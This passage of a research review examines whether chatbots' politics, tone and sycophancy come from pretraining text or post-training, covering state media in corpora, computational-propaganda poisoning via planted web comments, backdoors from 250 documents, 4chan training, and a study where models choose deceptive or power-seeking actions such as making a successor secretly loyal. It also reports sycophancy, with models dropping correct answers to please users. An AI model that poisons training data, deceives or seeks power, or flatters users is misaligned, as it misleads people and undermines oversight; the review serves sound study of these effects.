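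The questionnaire is a weak measure. Critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring, and it concentrates on Western debates. With RoBERTa, the score also depends on the probabilities of a few words, so a corpus that made "disagree" more common in general could change the score without changing the model's politics. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary partisan text can shift a language model's politics, but neither model had any post-training, so it doesn't show whether the shift would survive in a chatbot.

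### News scripted by the Chinese government

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), used a larger model, added post-training and compared several kinds of text from one country. Only one of their six studies changed the training text. In the others, they looked for government-directed text in corpora and for its expected effects in commercial models.

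Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed central government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They called the combined set state-coordinated media and searched for its wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article for human readers to generally suspect copying.

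About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia supplies. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of this text.

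In the second study, Waight and colleagues looked for traces of this text in commercial models. They picked 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words, and checked whether the models produced something close to the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, although the state phrases were harder to predict. The commercial models had therefore very probably trained on some of this text, but reproducing it does not show that they favour the government that wrote it.

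The third study tested that step. Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, partly because it had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted,
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length, and
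- random documents from CulturaX that did not match either of the state-coordinated sources.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They then gave each copy, and an original Llama 2 with no extra Chinese text, the same post-training on English instructions. They asked all the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government.

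After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on the other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random CulturaX documents said that it is. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and described China as a democratic country.

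The comparison between corpora is more informative than the 80% itself. The random documents control for the effect of learning Chinese, and the matched news controls for the effect of reading about Chinese politics. Scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, so something about the scripts themselves must matter. Waight and colleagues think that consistent wording makes ideas easier for a model to learn.

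The 80% figure is based on 144 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 87%. It measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so it would be the same whether the changes were slight or large.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in other languages, including English. It was larger in Japanese than in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Government text in one language can therefore affect users of another, though usually less.

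Several features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model. Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to balance the new articles, which came at the end of pretraining. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, a common way to save computing power. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, with fewer added weights and with post-training in Chinese. Still, they describe the result only as a plausible mechanism, because they don't know how closely it resembles the training of commercial models.

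### The same questions in Chinese and English

If state-coordinated media have influenced commercial models in this way, the models should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared each pair without knowing which answer came from which language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

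When a language model judged the answers, the figures for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. A fifth study found the same gap with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues repeated the language comparison with newer ones.

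The language comparison is an experiment, because the question stays the same and only the language changes. It shows that asking in Chinese causes a more favourable answer, but not which Chinese text is responsible. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their own country without government direction, and censorship removes criticism that would balance this favourable writing. Developers may also do less post-training in Chinese. The effect on questions about Russia and North Korea is consistent with state media influence, since state media may favour friendly governments, but it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

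A developer's choices can have a larger effect than the language of the prompt. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts. The models differ in both training text and post-training, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

The sixth study extends the language test to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were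 about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

This result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from other countries in many ways, including their wealth and how much text exists in their languages. A simple alternative explanation is that models are more positive about all governments in certain languages. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. They concede that no single study is decisive, but argue that state media control best fits all six. That is a reasonable reading, but it gives no estimate of how much of the gap in commercial models comes from state media.

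### How much state propaganda gets into training text

Counts by outlet suggest that state media make up a small part of most corpora. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of open training corpora. State media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, accounted for 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl. The share was 0.2% in Chinese and 1.0% in Russian, but 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. A government may therefore supply a substantial part of a smaller corpus even if it can barely affect the English one.

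The mix of state outlets has also changed, with outlets under editorial control supplying 93% of English state media pages in 2025, up from 39% in 2013. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets blocked the crawlers while controlled ones mostly did not. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, although some outlets had changed category. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. They also tested whether state media change models' answers, but they supplied the articles in the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether training on them has that effect.

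The 0.2% for Chinese isn't directly comparable with the 1.64% in CulturaX, because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with search results. Trained coders labeled 2,183 results in nine languages, and a blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda narratives. Many of these documents were on mainstream sites.

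*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text to reduce state propaganda. It argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, such as LGBT rights, so the text that remains online makes the official position look more widely shared than it is. Filtering out official pages does not restore the opinions that people were afraid to publish.

Propaganda in a web crawl may never reach a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, is too old to have trained on most of them. But when DFRLab gave it the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, it produced the rest almost word for word. In the same test, it did not reproduce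 text from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Common Crawl had also archived pages from a pro-China network, but without their text, because its crawler does not run the scripts that load it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments planted on other people's websites would end up in training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages in a recent crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters used for the Dolma 3 corpus. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that a given page would carry a planted comment into the corpus. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Earlier research found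 that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears in response to a trigger. To get comments into that many documents, a propagandist would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools. Changing a general opinion may take many more documents.

Graf and colleagues then trained models from scratch with planted text about brands, a harmless substitute for politics. The text favoured Citroën over Renault, for example, or Boeing over Airbus, and made up at most 0.1% of the tokens. At that level, their largest base model (1.3 billion weights) preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of new comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without the planted text. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations shrank the gap from 19 points to 2.6. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept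 less than 15%.

Most of the preference disappeared after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained nothing about these brands. This is a serious problem for inferring a chatbot's opinions from its pretraining text. The comparison is limited, however, because the planted text for each pair came from only 40 short exchanges, and even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

### Models trained on different text about AI

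Tice and colleagues also trained models from scratch, but much more of the effect survived in their experiment. They studied how a model behaves when it acts as an AI, rather than its politics. Web text contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and the researchers tested whether training on them makes a model more likely to act that way.

The researchers trained four main versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of keywords to find documents about AI, including science fiction about evil machines, and replaced those documents, about 9% of the total, with other text. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the tokens, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The invented documents were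 news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories, with about 2,800 of each type for every scenario.

Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each offering two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect would generalise.

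The base model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action in 45% of the covered scenarios. Removing text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding positive examples lowered it to 9%. The textbook scenarios gave similar results of 40%, 22% and 6%. The 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches bad conduct, because random guessing would give 50%. The 9% is too low to be the result of guessing. Since adding positive examples worked better than removing negative ones, good conduct seems to require training text that describes it, as well as an absence of bad examples.

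All the models then went through the same post-training. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action in the covered scenarios. It includes versions that received the invented documents only in the last 1% of base-model training. The last column gives results with the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

| Training text about AI | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the system prompt |
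|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Positive examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Positive examples at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Negative examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Negative examples at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

The difference between ordinary text and positive examples fell from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained. With the system prompt in place, positive examples at the end did as well as positive examples throughout and used a tenth as many tokens of invented text.

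The negative examples had a less predictable effect. When spread throughout training, they raised the base model's rate only from 45% to 51% and made no difference in the textbook scenarios. After post-training, the same model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, with a rate of 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that learned to represent it early, as in an experiment with text from the forum 4chan. But when the negative examples came at the end, the model remained worse than the ordinary one, at 43%. Counting the good and bad examples in a corpus is therefore not enough to predict how a chatbot will behave, because their timing can reverse the effect.

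The system prompt lowered every rate in the table by only one to six points, but the same sentence lowered the rate for Llama 2 7B from 44% to 19%, so its effect depends on how a model was trained. When Tice and colleagues used a shorter prompt that told the post-trained models only that they were AI assistants, the rate for the model trained on ordinary text rose from 35% to 41%, while the rate for the model trained without text about AI stayed at 31%. The mixture account predicts this difference, since the word "AI" can only call up a bad character if the model has read about one. However, the rise is only about two and a half times its standard error, and Tice and colleagues did not set out to test this.

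The researchers had too little computing power to train each version more than once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, although a gap of 25 points probably isn't. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in the world. The post-training was lighter than at a large company.

The effect was also narrow. Personality tests of the base models showed little difference on traits such as extraversion, and post-training removed most of the differences on darker traits such as narcissism. Stories about kind and loyal AI companions worked much less well than documents about the kinds of choices in the test. If political opinions behave the same way, general text with a liberal or conservative slant may affect a model less than explicit arguments about the policies researchers later ask it about.

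Several differences could explain why this effect mostly survived post-training and the brand preferences did not. Tice and colleagues used a share of invented text ten times the highest share in the brand experiment, with thousands of different documents per scenario. Their post-training data also mainly covered misuse by users, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking they tested for. But the brand experiment's fine-tuning data didn't cover brand preferences either, so a lack of relevant examples can't be the whole explanation. None of these researchers trained a model from scratch on a different balance of political text and then turned it into an assistant, which would be the most direct test of whether web text gives chatbots their politics.

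## Tone: hostile forum text and the assistant's voice

Tone covers hostility, politeness, formality and habits of phrasing. "Rent caps reduce the supply of housing" and "only an idiot supports rent caps" express the same stance in different tones. A model could therefore pick up a forum's tone without its opinions, and an instruction could change one without changing the other. In practice the two often appear together, as in the antisemitic posts that xAI's chatbot Grok wrote in 2025.

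Feng and colleagues studied partisan text without hate speech. Other researchers have tested the effect of hostile text by filtering it out of a corpus or adding it, and most of them used the same tool to measure the result.

### How researchers score hostility

That tool is the Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It gives a comment a "toxicity" score from 0 to 1, where toxic means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) explain in *RealToxicityPrompts* that Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites, and that the score can be read as a probability. They counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. Their own judgements agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on 100 web documents, but 80% of the time on 100 passages written by GPT-2.

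Perspective relies heavily on individual words. It overrates the hostility of text that mentions a minority identity, such as the sentence "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. It also misses hostility that contains no obvious slur. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a comparison of commercial moderation services, found Perspective and Microsoft's service the weakest at recognising implicit hate speech. A model that stops swearing can therefore score as less hostile while still disparaging people. The errors on identity terms also make the score depend on topic as well as tone, so a calm article about gay rights may score as more hostile than an equally calm one about tax.

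*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) adds that Jigsaw sometimes updated Perspective API without notice, so scores from different years may not be comparable. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers that discuss or rely on the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter pretraining text. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements exactly.

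### Toxic text from harmless openings

Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half and gave the first halves to five base models. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per opening. When the Perspective toxicity classifier rated the opening non-toxic, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation 50% of the time, and GPT-2 48%. For toxic openings, the figures were 87% for GPT-3 and 88% for GPT-2.

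The 50% is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries, which takes a rate of only about 2.7% per try if every opening carries the same risk. The sample was riskier than ordinary text because the researchers drew half of the sentences from those that Perspective rated toxic as a whole. More than a third of the harmless openings must therefore have come from toxic sentences. A model that predicts web text well should sometimes give such openings a toxic ending, as the original writers did.

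Perspective, a toxicity classifier, rated 4.3% of the documents in WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, as toxic. At least 40,000 documents in the corpus were pages that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted. To test whether training text caused GPT-2's toxic output, Gehman and colleagues continued the model's pretraining on about 150,000 documents. Training on non-toxic documents cut the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 23%, while training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. Banning a list of offensive words lowered the original 48% only to 43%. A model's hostility clearly depends on its training text, although further training on non-toxic text did not erase what GPT-2 had already learned.

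### What filtering costs

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing hostile documents before training, as part of a project that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. They removed documents from C4 that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. Stricter filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning for that task. The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average. Models trained with the least toxic documents removed instead were the best at recognising toxicity.

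Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of the Pile, each with one source removed. Removing social sources, which made up 1.2% of the text, barely changed the amount of toxic output. Removing books lowered it by 6.2%, because the books contained a lot of profanity and sexual content. A filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books made models more toxic. Choosing well-edited text therefore doesn't guarantee a polite model. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

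Filtering may harm performance partly because it leaves less text to train on. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this with a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) kept the documents and suppressed only the influence of the tokens that contributed most to toxic output, which made models up to ten times less toxic.

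### Adding 4chan on purpose

If a model has trouble recognising hostile text because it has read little of it, its own hostility might also be harder to remove. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding hostile text to the training data. They trained each version of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, twice on a fixed amount of clean web text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, a loss of clean text can't explain the results.

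Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length one. A value of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies on the same line as another concept's. If the direction for hostility overlaps with the one for politics, pushing the model away from hostility would also change what it writes about politics.

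They first measured entanglement in a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell towards the average as they added more examples of it. In Olmo-1B, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of the heads became especially good detectors. This is indirect evidence for the explanation, because the classifiers don't measure entanglement itself, and the average gain is small.

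The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose to 20%. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making them polite, including a written instruction to keep all output "respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content" and activation steering, which shifted the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. The table gives average Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, for the ToxiGen prompts, which concern minority groups, and for the prompts of Gehman and colleagues. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

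| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean text | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Gehman prompts, clean text | Gehman prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
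| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was more hostile than the clean model before treatment and less hostile after every treatment. The written instruction had no real effect on the clean model's answers to the Gehman prompts, but it cut the 4chan model's score by 21 points. Under the mixture account, this may be because a request for politeness can select a polite voice only if the model has learned to tell polite authors from hostile ones.

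Weak steering worked better than the instruction on the 4chan model and raised the loss only slightly. Strong steering raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. The advantage of 4chan text is also less uniform when models with similar losses are compared. The 4chan model with medium steering (loss 2.85) scored far lower on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88), 8.2 against 19.8, but the two scored about the same on the Gehman prompts.

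When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to force harmful answers. These attacks succeeded about 80% of the time against both models without steering. Strong steering reduced the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model.

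The finding applies to one kind of hostile text and one very small model, and all the toxicity scores came from Perspective. The 4chan posts came from the forum's Politically Incorrect board, so they contained strong opinions as well as abuse. Li and colleagues did not test whether the political opinions in the model's output also changed, or whether any such change persisted under the instruction that made it polite.

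### Favourite words and stock phrases

The chatbots most people use are courteous and don't sound like 4chan. They hedge, agree readily and often use the word "nuanced". Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can show when in training these habits appear.

Post-training is probably the main source of assistants' favourite words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the assistant, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The 0.6 rate reflects only one or two uses, so the exact multiple for "nuanced" means little. But 814 words were significantly more common in the assistant's text than in the base model's, and the assistant used all but one of them more than the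 human authors did. In an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward found that such words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's output.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether human judges could be the cause. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where companies often hire such judges, and showed them pairs of abstracts in which one contained more of the suspect words. In 4,039 usable ratings, people chose that abstract 52.4% of the time. Training on many such choices could turn this slight preference into a habit. The experiment makes preference training a plausible cause, but it doesn't rule out supervised fine-tuning, which the assistant version had also gone through.

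A model's opening phrases depend on the reward used in training as well as on the base model. In *BLEUBERI* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded for resembling reference answers began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!". When the reward came from a learned scoring model instead, it began 70.6% with "Sure!". Both openers were rare in the base Qwen model, and in Llama models regardless of how they were trained. *BLEUBERI* suggests that the training may have amplified a faint tendency from Qwen's pretraining.

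Developers can also train a habit away. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted four em dashes in about 8,200 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in about 9,200 words from the assistant version. An OpenAI model used 14 per thousand words. Four dashes are too few to prove much about Llama, and the comparison did not include OpenAI's base model. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes another familiar habit, the emphatic correction ("it's not this, it's that"), to advertising copy on the web and, more strongly, to preference training, but notes that it did not compare base models with assistants.

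OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit, in which the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality used a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per answer as the other settings. The cause was a training reward that was meant to encourage this personality and gave higher scores to answers with creatures in them. During training, goblins became more common by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, so a tone that began under a system prompt had become part of the model's default.

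Web text still explains part of the assistant's voice. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including base models, with human writing and found that they all overused "However" at the start of a sentence. The models' use of most of the 24 features tested, including hedging, differed from human use, and post-training did not reduce the problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that base models were closer to human writing than post-trained models, with the base version of Llama 3.1 the closest. It partly attributes an older OpenAI base model's good result to training data that contained no text from earlier language models. Newer base models are trained on such text, so they can now pick up an assistant's habits from the web, which may be why the two studies differ.

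### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer it infers the user wants, and it involves both tone and opinion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at every training stage of three open models with three to eight billion weights: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The table shows the range across the three models.

| How often the model… | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
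|---|---|---|---|---|
| drops a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

The models' flattering manner increased most during supervised fine-tuning. Emotional validation and reluctance to give direct guidance both jumped at that stage in all three models. The base models already commonly accepted the user's framing of a problem. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

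The base models may agree with stated opinions because they are continuing the document, not because they are flattering the user. In that test, the prompt begins with a person describing their background and beliefs, and a model that continues in the same voice will agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models rarely gave up a correct answer when challenged without reasons, while post-trained models did. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the users' objections included reasons and citations, which gave a base model more to continue from.

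*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defends the older view that preference training is to blame for sycophancy. It proves that this training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. That condition can hold for one developer's data and not another's, so the proof is compatible with the mixed results in the table. Yang and colleagues also point out that stronger commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had themselves been through preference training, so human judges may have shaped the flattery indirectly, through those models. Either way, models seem to get their readiness to go along with a user's premise from web text and most of their warmth from post-training.

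### Whether tone is easier to override than opinion

Tone is probably easier to override, at least where an instruction can name the habit. OpenAI had started training a new model before it found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. When staff saw the same habit in the new model, they added an instruction against it to Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI does not report how well this worked. In the 4chan experiment, the instruction to be polite cut hostility by 20 points or more in a model trained on hostile text. By contrast, *PICLe* found that telling Llama-2 to assume a named persona failed to bring its attitudes into line with that persona's. Given only a persona's name, a model has to work out what such a person believes about each question, whereas a request for politeness specifies the desired result.

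The same instruction, however, had no effect on the clean model for one of the two sets of prompts. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic. Putting the non-toxic label before each harmless opening lowered the share of openings that got a toxic continuation only from 48% to 44%. These were all small base models, which follow instructions poorly, so current assistants should do better.

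Changing the tone can also change the content, so an operator who asks only for a more cautious voice may get a less informative answer. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) told two assistant models to use words such as "may" and "might" instead of stating facts directly. The instruction did not limit length or detail, but the answers became about 26% less comprehensive.

None of these studies measured tone and political stance in the same model under instructions of similar strength, so the comparison is between different models on different scales. Whether a system prompt can override a trait may also depend on the trait. A greeting or a favourite word is easy to forbid once someone has noticed it, but the habit of accepting whatever the user assumes is harder to describe in a sentence, and the base models already had it.

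## Which stage of training the opinions come from

Post-training is the main alternative to web text as the source of a chatbot's politics. The people who write and judge answers at this stage, often under a company's written rules, could give a model a lean that its corpus did not. In support of this view, chatbots from many companies score left of centre on political tests, while base models tend to score near the middle. Training a finished chatbot on a few million tokens of partisan text can also move it left or right. Some companies shape their models' political behaviour on purpose. Anthropic, for example, rewards even-handed traits during training.

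One argument that opinions come from web text is that models train on far more of it than post-training data. Waight et al. and Tice et al. also gave models identical post-training and still found differences that came from the earlier text. Defenders of this view explain the neutral results from base models by arguing that a base model may have absorbed a lean that no questionnaire can bring out until post-training teaches it to answer questions.

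### Early tests of base models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of them now obsolete. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For one question, the similarity between a model and a group is

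1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's. The scores below are averages over all the questions, and 1 would be a perfect match.

| Political group | OpenAI davinci (base) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) |
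|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

This study's scores only weakly support the claim that base models lean right, though later papers often cite it for that claim. All the base models matched moderates best, and davinci matched liberals and conservatives almost equally well. After post-training, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 matched liberals best. AI21's post-trained model had moved slightly toward liberals but still matched moderates best.

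The answers from OpenAI's post-trained models also resembled those of people with high incomes and college degrees. OpenAI reported that the crowdworkers for an earlier model, InstructGPT, were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. This suggests that the people who judge answers during post-training may shape a model's opinions, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI has not disclosed who those people were for its commercial models.

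The similarity score favors base models because it rewards spreading probability across answers. Suppose that 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the public choose the four answers on a scale. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.87, while a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.77. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, so it was bound to match most groups less well. The best match for all five political groups was OpenAI's ada, a small base model. Most of the models came closer to a group's opinions when the prompt told them to answer as one of its members, but ada did not. Its high scores may come more from spreading its probability across answers than from any resemblance to Americans' opinions.

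*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reports the results of giving 11 political tests to 24 chatbots and five base models, ten times each. On the political compass test, the chatbots averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social one, both left of centre. The base models scored near the centre on most tests, and their scores were hard to tell from those of random answers.

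The base models' answers may in effect have been random. About 42% of their replies did not contain a usable answer, compared with 11% for the chatbots. Rozado had GPT-3.5 match the replies to the tests' answer options, then checked a sample by hand. In that sample, the hand check agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93% of the chatbots' replies but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado therefore calls the result for base models inconclusive.

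### What a neutral score can hide

Because a base model only continues text, its reply to a survey question may have nothing to do with the question. Random answers pull a score towards the middle. If a model would support a policy 70% of the time when it responds to the question, but does so in only half of its replies and picks at random in the rest, it will appear to support the policy 60% of the time. In general,

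measured lean = real lean × share of meaningful answers

A base model can also score zero even if it understands every question. Under the mixture account, it continues a questionnaire as many different respondents would, and their opposing views cancel out. Post-training could then produce a political lean even if it included no political content. If it makes the model write like a careful, educated professional, the model may adopt the opinions that such writers tend to express on the web. Rozado allows for a similar possibility, that a preference comes from the corpus but emerges only after politically neutral fine-tuning.

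One way around the problem is to let base models write freely. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had models write policy recommendations, and comments on 290 public figures. He compared their wording with phrases typical of each party in the US Congress, and had GPT-4o mini judge the political leaning of the recommendations and the warmth of the comments. Base models leaned left on all three measures, though much less than chatbots. On questionnaires, they again scored in the centre.

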